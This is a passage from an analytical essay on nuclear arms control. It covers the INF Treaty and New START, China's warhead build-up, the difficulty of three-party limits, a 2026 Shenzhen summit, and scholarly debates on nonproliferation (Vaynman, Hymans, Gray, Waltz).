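The INF Treaty is more likely to have caused the cuts it required. Pershing II missiles were new, and European governments had accepted them despite huge protests, so the United States was unlikely to remove them without getting something in return. Gorbachev might have scrapped some SS-20s to save money, but probably not all of them, and certainly not the Oka, which had just entered service. The two countries agreed to these cuts four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Still, the treaty covered only a small part of their arsenals. Even if each of the 2,692 missiles had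 carried three warheads, as only the SS-20 did, the total would be about 8,100 warheads, compared with a worldwide reduction of some 58,000 since 1986.

Most of the fall in warheads therefore came from the end of the rivalry and from decisions that each government made alone. The treaties may have made those decisions easier. Perkovich argues that restraint and political relations improve each other. By September 1991, inspectors had given Bush three years of evidence that the Soviet Union was keeping its word, though nobody can measure how much this influenced him.

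### Vaynman: doubt as an opening for agreement

Jane Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty about a rival can be enough to bring about an arms control agreement, even without trust. In her theory, agreements become more likely when a rival's domestic politics are volatile, for example after a change of leader or during mass protests, because other governments become less sure that its old policy will continue. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

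When states become less certain about each other, the kind of agreement they seek depends on what they believed before. States that trusted each other, and may have restrained themselves informally, hedge by signing a formal treaty with light monitoring. States that expected each other to cheat, and had no agreement, may take a risk on one, but only with intrusive inspections.

Suppose a state gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Inspections impose a loss of 2 but reduce the loss from cheating to 5.

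| Chance that the rival cheats | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −5.5 |
| 50% | −5 | +0.5 |
| 10% | +7 | +6.5 |

If there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival will cheat, no deal is worth having. At 50 per cent, a deal is worth having only with inspections. At 10 per cent, the drawbacks of inspections outweigh their benefits.

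American behaviour in 1987 fits this well. Vaynman opens with a meeting in a Miami hotel that September, where Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev's reforms would provide a "breathing space" before a further increase in Soviet military power. The National Security Archive says he was almost completely wrong, but his memo shows that the administration signed without agreeing that Gorbachev was sincere. The inspections made that disagreement less important. In her 2014 dissertation, the forerunner of the book, Vaynman analysed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that such agreements were more likely after leadership changes and unrest.

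The Soviet side fits this explanation less well. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev studied Reagan's domestic troubles, above all the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, but he concluded that a weakened president would negotiate seriously only if the Soviet Union made a major new offer. That is a reason to make concessions quickly, and it doesn't depend on greater uncertainty about whether the Americans would cheat.

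The theory also has trouble explaining why the deal took the form it did. The United States had been offering zero since 1981, but the Soviet Union only later accepted it, along with cuts more than twice as large as the American ones. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev’s Nuclear Learning* that earlier Soviet leaders were convinced they must keep nuclear parity at any cost. Gorbachev thought the country was spending too much on its military, and he faced American missiles that his predecessors had failed to keep out of Europe. His aims explain the concessions better than uncertainty does, though uncertainty helps explain why Americans who distrusted him were willing to accept them.

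Leonid Brezhnev's death in 1982 and Yuri Andropov's in 1984 also changed the Soviet leadership, but neither led to a treaty. Their successors were old members of the same ruling group, so foreign governments may have expected little to change. But if only some successions create useful doubt, it is hard to predict which ones will. The withdrawals of 1991 also fit the theory poorly. By then the two governments were on good terms and Soviet politics were extremely volatile, so the theory predicts a lightly monitored treaty. The two governments chose informal promises instead because a treaty would have been too slow.

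### The end of the INF Treaty

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, ten years after the last missile it covered was eliminated. Russian officials began to complain about the treaty soon afterwards. According to an article on the website Russia Matters, their unease dates to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Between 2005 and 2007, Russian officials suggested that Russia might leave the INF Treaty unless other countries also gave up missiles of the kind it banned, but none was willing.

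In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the INF Treaty prohibited. The State Department repeated the charge every year until 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. NATO later identified the missile as the SSC-8, which Russia calls the 9M729. American officials said Russia had tried to disguise the missile by testing it at long range from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a sea-based missile, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher.

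Russia first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. It then acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it put the missile's canister and launcher on display. NATO governments dismissed the display because the canister did not reveal the missile's range. Russia also made its own charges, the most serious being that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the necessary software and equipment.

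NATO members supported the American finding, and Russia never offered a test that would have settled the matter. But the evidence came from secret intelligence, which the United States would publish only in part. Inspectors with the access they had in 1990 might have been able to examine the Russian missile and the American launchers in Romania. Perkovich suggests that a country may cheat because the balance of forces has shifted against it since it signed, and that Russia may have seen the treaty this way. The ban had never covered missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was strong, and some of Russia's neighbours now had land-based missiles that the treaty barred Russia from matching.

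The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania, which made Russia's complaint about them look more reasonable than American officials had conceded.

China was never a party to the INF Treaty. It had few of the banned missiles in 1987, but an American admiral told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of its land-based missile force would violate the treaty if it joined. President Trump gave China's absence as one reason for leaving. China had little reason to join a wider version, and refused. It would have had to scrap most of its land-based missiles, many of them non-nuclear weapons for a war over Taiwan, while the United States kept its own missiles at sea and in the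 air. Anderson and Nelson, in *The INF Treaty*, call the agreement a "spectacular, inflexible, time-bound success". Its two members had no way to adjust it when a third country built the weapons they had given up.

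## The end of New START and the three-way contest with China

After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, New START was the only agreement still limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed it in 2010 to replace START I. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The limits did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons.

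Unlike START I, New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so a country could comply by removing warheads and leaving the missile in its silo. Only an inspector could confirm it had done so. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors counted covered warheads much as they had under START I.

### How the treaty lapsed

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted. In February 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years, the only extension its terms allowed. When the United States tried to resume inspections in 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions put its inspectors at a disadvantage.

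In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, he said Russia couldn't let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He also complained that NATO specialists had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones. This matches the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections will help an attacker, although everyone already knew where the bases were and Russia also wanted to put pressure on the United States over the war.

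Russia and the United States both promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but they stopped exchanging data. American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit, though they did not think Russia was far above it.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, which would give negotiators time to work on a successor. President Trump did not take up the offer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest arsenals without binding limits.

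Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that an agreement ignoring China's build-up would make the United States and its allies less safe. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, welcomed the end of what he called "unilateral restraint". The Kremlin said American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed to start new talks as soon as possible. China regretted the treaty's expiry and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer, but refused to join any disarmament talks itself.

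Rubio's argument was a better reason to want a future treaty with China than to refuse another year of limits on Russia. Russia has about seven times as many usable warheads as China, and without limits it can add stored warheads to missiles it already has, while China has to build new ones, which takes longer. But compliance with the limits was becoming harder to check without inspections, and the limits would also have stopped the United States from loading more warheads in response to China. On 1 October 2026 Putin said that Russia was still willing to talk but had received no answer to its proposals, according to Vedomosti's *Путин* (2026).

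### China's build-up

For decades after its first test in 1964, China kept about 200 warheads. Rubio wrote in February 2026 that China's arsenal had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600, and would exceed 1,000 by 2030. The 2030 figure is the Pentagon's projection. SIPRI estimates that China had 620 warheads at the start of 2026.

China would have to build faster to meet the Pentagon's projection. SIPRI estimates that it added only about 20 warheads during 2025. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, it would need another 380 in five years, or 76 a year. The Pentagon has acknowledged that production was slower in 2024 but has not changed its projection. It has also underestimated China's growth before. In 2020 it expected the stockpile to roughly double in ten years, and China passed that level in about three.

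Silo construction is easier to observe from space than warhead production. The Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* reports that China had 20 silos in 2020 and is heading for at least 350, more than Russia has. It has also increased its uranium enrichment by half since the start of 2025, far beyond the needs of its power stations. The rest of its force is weaker. China has only six missile submarines, which stay close to home because they are noisy, and about a fifth as many strategic bombers as its rivals.

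Chinese officials say they refuse talks because their arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Ambassador Shen Jian said in February that China's forces were "not on the same scale" as theirs. China holds that the two countries have a special responsibility to cut first. A freeze would make China's inferiority permanent, and equality would require the United States and Russia to give up most of their weapons.

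China also relies on secrecy. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving an attack. The Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* argues that data exchanges and inspections would give an enemy targeting information, so China's resistance to them follows from its doctrine and a better offer would not end it. The Hindustan Times analysis instead treats the no-first-use promise as little more than cover, and argues that China wants a force strong enough to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

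On either view, China will have more reason to negotiate once its arsenal is larger. Inspections would leave a larger force less exposed, and China could bargain as an equal. The Soviet Union accepted a freeze only once it had nearly caught up with the United States. If China follows the same course, serious talks may not begin until the 2030s. The Hindustan Times cites a Pentagon assessment that China will reach about 1,780 warheads around 2035, roughly the number that the United States and Russia each keep ready for use.

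### Why three parties are harder than two

Two rivals that both insist on equality can agree on any equal ceiling, such as New START's 1,550. With a third country, this may no longer work. Suppose Russia will accept no ceiling lower than the American one, while the United States, afraid of facing Russia and China together, wants to match the two combined. If *U*, *R* and *C* are the American, Russian and Chinese ceilings, the two demands are

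*R* ≥ *U*

*U* ≥ *R* + *C*

Since *R* is at least as large as *U*, the second demand can be met only if *C* is zero. Any Chinese arsenal at all makes agreement impossible, however high the other ceilings are. If the three start at 1,550, 1,550 and 600 warheads, the demands push the numbers up without end:

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,550 | 1,550 | 600 |
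| The United States matches the other two combined | 2,150 | 1,550 | 600 |
| Russia matches the United States | 2,150 | 2,150 | 600 |
| The United States matches the other two again | 2,750 | 2,150 | 600 |

Each round adds 600 warheads to both larger arsenals, even though China has built nothing more. If China also wanted equality, each round would increase the number of warheads it had to build.

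The United States has not formally demanded parity with Russia and China combined. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the country didn't need more nuclear weapons than the two combined to deter them. American submarines at sea would survive an attack by either country or both. But the same year a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that planned American forces were not enough to deter two major nuclear rivals at once.

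The disagreement is largely about targets. If American forces only need to be able to destroy Chinese cities in retaliation, China's new silos make little difference to how many warheads they need. If they must be able to destroy the silos, aiming two warheads at each of the 330 new ones takes 660 more warheads, over 40 per cent of the number New START allowed.

Several countries can agree on unequal ceilings if none of them insists on matching the rest combined. In a 1922 treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its lower limit and left the treaty at the end of 1936. China would probably also resent a permanently lower limit than those of the United States and Russia.

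A shared limit on missiles and bombers might avoid the problem. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the scholar Jeffrey Lewis as thinking that China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700, even if it fills every launcher it is building. China plans about 550 launchers for long-range missiles on land, and its six submarines carry 12 missiles each, for a total of 622 before adding a small number of bombers. All three countries could accept 700 without scrapping much. But like the SALT limits on launchers, this would still let each of them put more warheads on its missiles, and the think tank warns that it could become unstable without formal verification.

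### Missile defence, European arsenals and secret tests

China wants the United States to give up missile defence as a condition for talks, according to Portal Obronny. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a national missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, which is supposed to include interceptors in space. The ABM Treaty would have banned such a system.

Interceptors threaten a small arsenal much more than a large one. Suppose a defence can stop 100 warheads. If only 100 Chinese warheads survived an American first strike, none would get through, whereas if 1,000 Russian ones survived, 900 would. China would take a serious risk by capping its warheads while the United States remained free to add interceptors. Nobody knows whether Golden Dome will work, but China has to decide now how many missiles it may need in ten years. The United States has shown no interest in new limits on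 interceptors.

Russia has its own condition for multilateral talks. In TASS's *Russia not going to push China into arms control talks with US*, its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, says they should first bring in America's nuclear-armed allies in Europe. The Soviet Union made a similar demand at the start of the INF talks. Britain and France have 515 usable warheads between them, not many fewer than China's 620, so it is hard to justify counting China's but not theirs. Yet both governments have been reluctant to join wider talks, for the same reason as China, and both have announced increases. If Russia insisted on matching the United States, Britain and France together, the numbers in the example would rise even faster.

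Accusations of secret testing have added to the distrust. The day after New START expired, DiNanno said China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons. He accused China's army of concealing the tests. Shen called the charge unfounded and said China was keeping its promise to suspend testing.

Outsiders cannot easily settle this. The monitoring network set up under the test ban treaty was designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons or more, and setting off a small device in a large underground cavity muffles the shock. The treaty allows inspectors to look for evidence at the test site only once it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Chinese and American officials discussed the allegations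 quietly during 2026, on the sidelines of other meetings. The two countries last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to hold another meeting, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The Shenzhen summit

Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together. Trump had hoped to start three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons. The joint statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Reagan and Gorbachev adopted in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits or timetable and did not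 say who would take part or where.

In his opening remarks, printed in The Business Times' *Here’s what Trump, Putin and Xi said at unprecedented sitdown*, Trump said, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them." He immediately added that the three countries must cooperate to stop nuclear weapons spreading to other countries, and gave his Iran policy as an example. That morning he had told Fox News that China would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States cut 2,000 of its own. That cut would still have left the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times as many as China.

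Xi repeated China's long-standing call for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association noticed that he did not mention China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. He may have been signalling some flexibility or may simply have left the condition out of a short statement.

Putin did not mention nuclear weapons in his opening remarks. Afterwards he acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the value of guardrails for artificial intelligence.

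Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, called the nuclear passage "useful but woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in January 2022 that included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would stop the build-up soonest, but China would have to concede the most, since it is still far behind and has more launchers planned than missiles to put in them.

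The declaration calls the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries a problem but sets no limit on the three arsenals, which together hold about nine-tenths of the world's warheads. As in the 1960s, when the superpowers colluded to stop others from getting the bomb, the leaders found it easier to agree about other countries' weapons than about their own. Even that agreement may be weak, since two months earlier Russia and China had voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council.

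The dialogue could still produce modest safeguards against accidental war. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily warned the United States before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a round-the-clock communications centre like those in Washington and Moscow. On the morning of 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Russia that American forces were not on alert against it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the summit that officials from the three countries would stay in contact, but in December Kimball wrote that no arms control negotiations had begun.

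## Why controls on new entrants did better, and how much better

At Shenzhen, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed that nuclear weapons should not spread to other countries, but set no limits on their own arsenals. The table compares four efforts to hold back new entrants with three efforts to limit existing arsenals.

| Case | States under limits | Enforcers | What they checked | Outcome |
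|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | All members except the five recognised nuclear states | IAEA inspectors and the superpowers | Nuclear material, mostly at declared sites | 191 parties; North Korea left and built the bomb |
| South Korea, Taiwan, Ukraine | Two countries under American protection and one with inherited Soviet weapons | The United States, joined by Russia over Ukraine | Reactors and reprocessing work; the return of warheads to Russia | None has the bomb; Russia later invaded Ukraine |
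| India, Pakistan, North Korea | Buyers of nuclear technology | Supplier states, the United States and, later, the UN Security Council | Exports and some imported equipment | All three built the bomb |
| Iraq, Syria, Iran | Three treaty members with suspect programmes | Israel and the United States | Targets found by spies and satellites; in Iraq after 1991, almost any site | None is known to have built a bomb; nobody can verify where Iran's enriched uranium is |
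| SALT and the ABM Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union | Each other | Silos, submarines and radars, by satellite | Strategic warheads nearly doubled between 1972 and 1980; missile defences stayed small |
| INF Treaty and START I | The same two | Each other | Destruction of missiles, factory exits, warheads on missiles | Both sides destroyed thousands of weapons; the INF Treaty ended in 2019 |
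| New START and talks with China | The United States and Russia, but not China | Each other | Warheads on missiles, until 2020 | The treaty expired in 2026 and China is still building |

Both groups include successes and failures. Export controls and sanctions failed to stop any of the three countries in the third row, while the INF Treaty eliminated every missile the two sides had declared. Still, only four countries have built the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, whereas both superpowers kept adding warheads for years after they began to limit their forces.

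### Coercion and shared interest

Strong states can put pressure on weak ones, but nobody can safely coerce an established nuclear power. In *The Nonproliferation Complex*, Craig and Ruzicka (2013) criticise the organisations that campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons, partly for giving powerful states a permanent excuse for war. They note that a war against Iran would be bad, while one against China or Russia would be "out of the question".

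South Korea and Taiwan gave in because they depended on the United States for nuclear technology and protection, and Syria was too weak to retaliate against Israel. But North Korea was poor and isolated, and neither sanctions nor threats stopped it, even before it had a bomb. It had little American trade or aid to lose, and its artillery could shell Seoul if war broke out. A weak country is hard to coerce unless it also needs something from the countries that oppose its programme.

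Coercion works better when the major powers do not undercut one another. The superpowers cooperated in this way, which Coe and Vaynman call collusion, because both benefited when other countries did not get the bomb. In their own arms race, each could hope to gain an advantage over the other, so they had less reason to agree to limits.

But the major powers have often put other goals ahead of stopping new nuclear states. The United States did so when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and China did so when it helped Pakistan against India, their common rival.

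### Bans and ceilings

A ban on a weapon can be easier to check than a ceiling, because a single sighting proves a violation. This helped the INF Treaty, but it helps the Non-Proliferation Treaty less. That treaty bars non-nuclear members from having even one bomb, but its inspectors mostly check nuclear material, and members may enrich uranium as long as they declare it. Seeing a centrifuge plant therefore doesn't by itself prove cheating, just as a photograph of one SS-20 would not have proved a violation of a ceiling of 300. Iraq, Syria and North Korea all broke the rules for years before outsiders found out.

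Craig and Ruzicka also point out that a little cheating could defeat a total ban on nuclear weapons. A few missiles hidden under such a ban could threaten a large country's survival, whereas one or two ships hidden under a ban on navies could not. They therefore expect the last nuclear powers to stop short of full disarmament for fear that one of them would cheat. A missed weapon is less dangerous when inspectors are checking a new entrant, because the established powers keep their own weapons. A secret Libyan bomb would have frightened Libya's neighbours, but it would not have let Libya dictate to the United States.

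Inspections also reveal less that an attacker could use when a country has no arsenal to target. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security for most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not for Iran, which has good reason to expect more bombing. New entrants are therefore easier to monitor than established powers, but the ban itself is only a small part of the reason.

### The cost of giving weapons up

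Countries usually find it easier to forgo nuclear weapons than to give them up. A country that has the bomb has already paid for it and built its defence plans around it, and its laboratories, factories and armed forces have an interest in keeping it. South Africa is the only country to have dismantled an arsenal it built itself. It did so after its troops had left the war in Angola, while its government was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, but it could not launch them.

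Some weapons are easy to give up, however. The United States and Russia have each cut their usable stockpiles by nearly nine-tenths from their peaks, because a few thousand warheads can still destroy any attacker. Giving up the last hundred would be much harder than giving up the first 20,000. The difficulty of disarming therefore better explains why no established power has given up all its weapons than why the world's arsenals grew to 70,000 warheads.

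### How many states wanted the bomb?

Most countries may never have needed much restraining. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that nuclear weapons do such vast and indiscriminate damage that they are useless for almost every military purpose, so a government that tries to build them looks "paranoid and power-mad" rather than prudent. He lists events that might have set off a rush for the bomb, including India's test in 1974, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986 and the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. No rush followed, and he wrote in 2013 that fewer countries than ever were doing suspicious nuclear work.

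If he is right, the superpowers wanted more warheads and most other countries did not want any, which would explain much of the difference even if controls had no effect. McNamara's 1963 assessment that most countries had little motivation to build a bomb supports this. So does the case of Canada, which could have built one early but never seriously tried.

But demand depended partly on policy. Twelve of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and Sweden's leaders said their choice depended on West Germany's. In *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, Scheinman (2021) reviews the countries that built nuclear weapons and concludes that security was a motive in every case. Pakistan and Israel had fought several wars with their neighbours, and India feared both China and Pakistan. Security guarantees and the treaty made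 some other countries feel safer.

Weak demand probably explains more of the difference than coercion or inspections do, because most countries have had little interest in nuclear weapons. Controls had their largest effect on the smaller group of countries that were able to build them and tempted to do so.

### Hymans on badly run weapons programmes

Even governments that badly wanted the bomb became worse at building it. Hymans counts 17 "dedicated" weapons projects, meaning those that a country's top leaders had clearly committed to completing.

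| | Begun before 1970 | Begun since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Failed | – | Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq, Syria |
| Undecided in 2013 | – | Iran |
| Average time to succeed | about 7 years | about 17 years |

This is unlikely to be chance. There are 19,448 ways to choose seven projects out of 17, and only 120 of them pick seven of the ten successes:

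120 ÷ 19,448 ≈ 0.006

If success were unrelated to starting date, the chance that all seven early projects succeeded would be about 0.6 per cent. The average of 17 years is less reliable, because it comes from only three countries and South Africa was fairly quick.

The slowdown is surprising because the science had become less secret and more of the equipment was for sale. Hymans doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves most of the credit, because inspections and export bans were "quite feeble" until the early 1990s, long after the slowdown began. He also rules out a lack of money, since the countries that failed were richer on average when they started their projects, with incomes of $5,520 a head in 1990 international dollars, compared with $3,773 for those that succeeded.

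Hymans's own explanation is how the projects were managed. Scientists and engineers build bombs efficiently when they control their own work and can tell their superiors unwelcome facts. Most early projects belonged to countries whose institutions kept politicians out of technical decisions. Hymans calls these institutions "legal-rational", a term from the sociologist Max Weber. Most later projects belonged to "neopatrimonial" states, where a strongman rules through personal loyalty and the civil service expects him to interfere. Such a ruler is likely to interfere more the more he wants the bomb.

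China in the 1950s and 1960s looks like an exception, since Mao Zedong's government was poor and chaotic. Hymans credits the project's success to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran it and protected its experts from political campaigns. China tested its first bomb after nine years, three years ahead of schedule. Two years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists to work on pig farms and badly delayed the country's nuclear submarine. A merely competent manager might not have finished the bomb before the Cultural Revolution began.

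Iraq had money but poor management. By 1991 it had spent about a billion dollars and produced no highly enriched uranium of its own. The IAEA later estimated that Iraq could not have built a bomb from its own material before 1994, and Hymans thinks even that date is too early. Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, judged that Iraq had come close to being able to build one. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree mainly about whether Iraq could have solved the remaining technical problems, a question the Gulf War left unsettled. Both accept that Israel's attack in 1981 set off the secret programme.

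Critics accept that bad management slowed many programmes but doubt that it explains so much. In a discussion of Hymans's book by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), Matthew Fuhrmann points out that Stalin's Soviet Union was also neopatrimonial, yet ran the second most efficient weapons project in history. He also thinks Hymans sets aside rival explanations too quickly. The United States hurried because it was fighting a world war, and Brazil may have slowed because its surroundings had become safer.

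Gaurav Kampani, another of the reviewers, notes that Saddam Hussein left Iraq's nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames a domineering chief scientist, a shortage of skilled people and weak industry. He asks how the Iraqi state succeeded with chemical weapons, biological weapons and ballistic missiles if it could not manage a large weapons project.

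Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies which an unusual manager can overcome, and that states lie along a range between his two types. In China, he says, a faction that favoured orderly government competed with Mao's, and the bomb project did best when the orderly faction was ahead. These qualifications make the theory more believable but harder to test, because a neopatrimonial state's success can always be explained by a good manager or a sensible faction. Hymans also calls his numerical measure of government quality crude.

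His argument against the treaty also leaves out other forms of pressure. In the 1970s American pressure stopped French sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, well before inspections improved. Three of the six failed projects ended after outside intervention: American pressure on South Korea, Israeli bombing in Syria and Iraq's defeat in war. Poor management may have given outsiders time to intervene, but their intervention was still necessary.

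Controls may have helped produce Hymans's pattern. If guarantees and the threat of sanctions persuaded well-run countries not to start weapons programs, most of the countries that did start after 1970 would have been badly run. Miller found the same kind of selection effect in the record of sanctions. In a review of Hymans's book, Michael Chase of the US Naval War College concludes that the countries most likely to build a bomb quickly are advanced American allies such as Japan and South Korea, so keeping them reassured matters more than the failures of Libya or Iraq might suggest.

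Hymans concludes that governments usually have time for patient diplomacy. He warned that bombing Iran could speed up its programme by rallying reluctant scientists behind the government. More than a decade later Iran still had no known bomb, which fits his view of its slow progress, but by 2025 it had enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs. North Korea gives more reason to doubt his conclusion, because it shows that a badly managed programme can become dangerous if it lasts long enough. In 2013 Kampani described North Korea as "hugely unsuccessful" at making reliable warheads, and it now has about 60.

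### Gray's paradox and the treaties of 1987 and 1991

Hostility between the superpowers may have made limits on their arsenals much harder to achieve than limits on other countries. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the hostility that leads states to arm also prevents them from agreeing to stop. They can agree once the hostility fades, but by then the agreement matters little. Payne's tribute to Gray in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020) quotes his conclusion that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, similarly thought that arms control depended on political relations far more than it improved them.

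The end of New START fits this argument, since Russia suspended the treaty over the war in Ukraine. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, extends the argument to China. He thinks China is building up its arsenal to gain power at America's expense, so it is unlikely to negotiate the build-up away.

The treaties of 1987 and 1991 are a harder test for Gray. The two sides signed the INF Treaty four years before the Soviet Union collapsed and had finished destroying the banned missiles by then, although Payne says that American hopes for arms control were largely frustrated until the collapse and the improvement in relations. Relations had been improving since 1985, as Gray's defenders could point out, but in December 1987 the Soviet army was still fighting Afghan rebels whom the United States was arming, and American officials were still arguing over whether Gorbachev was sincere.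 The missiles also mattered, since NATO had gone through years of protest to install its own.

START I supports Gray's argument more, because it took effect only after the Soviet Union had broken up, when Russia could not have afforded to keep all its missiles anyway.

Gray's argument would be impossible to refute if every successful treaty counted as proof that relations were already good enough. A fairer reading is that rivals can agree on something important when they are neither implacable enemies nor friends. Vaynman's theory, in which doubt about a rival's intentions creates an opening for agreement, describes one such period, and the 1972 ABM Treaty came during another. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes the tradition opposed to Gray's, in which potential adversaries design technical limits to make their competition cheaper and less risky.

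Some of Gray's followers make stronger claims than his argument requires. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, writes that the United States strictly keeps its agreements while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. She is right that Soviet warheads multiplied after 1972 and that Russia violated New START. But SALT did not limit warheads, and the Soviet Union scrapped older launchers to stay within the limits it had accepted.

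The paradox does not apply to agreements about third parties. The superpowers completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while American soldiers were fighting a North Vietnamese army that the Soviet Union helped to arm. Although they were enemies, both superpowers wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

### Counting states and counting warheads

The size of the success against new entrants depends heavily on the forecast one compares it with.

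| Forecast | Nuclear states expected | Actual number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's highest figure for the 1970s | 25 | 7 in 1975 | 18 |
| Kennedy's range for 1975 | 15 to 20 | 7 | 8 to 13 |
| McNamara, if all eight countries he named went ahead by 1973 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| McNamara, if only those he rated "moderate to high" or above did so | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Scheinman calls the small number of nuclear states a remarkable achievement, given predictions of 20 to 25. By McNamara's own ratings, the achievement by 1973 was holding back one country, Egypt. Neither the predictions nor the ratings are a good estimate of what would have happened without controls. American guarantees already existed when McNamara made his ratings, so comparing outcomes with those ratings may miss some of the restraint the guarantees produced.

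People usually compare the number of nuclear states with alarming forecasts, but they compare the number of warheads with earlier totals or with the disarmament promised in Article VI. Both efforts failed during the 1970s if the standard is no growth. Between 1970 and 1980, American and Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 5,800 to 15,200, while the number of nuclear states rose from six to seven or eight.

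The comparison also depends on the starting date. In 1986, eight countries, including South Africa, had nuclear weapons or had already tested a nuclear device, and nine have weapons today. Over the same 40 years, the number of warheads fell by 83 per cent. Someone who began counting in 1986 would conclude that limits on arsenals had done better, even though treaties caused only part of the fall.

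Controls on new entrants probably did better over the whole period, but by less than Kennedy's figures imply. Pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and guarantees and the treaty probably held back a few other capable countries, with West Germany the most likely example. That amounts to a handful of countries rather than 15 or 20.

### Waltz and Sagan on new nuclear states

Counting also cannot settle whether one new nuclear state matters more than a thousand extra warheads. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued that the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. He thought the consequences of nuclear war are so obvious that governments become cautious once they have the bomb. He expected a world of countries that nobody dared to attack, and wrote near the end of his life that an Iranian bomb could bring peace to the Middle East. If he was right,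 the efforts to hold back new nuclear states were not worthwhile, even though they succeeded.

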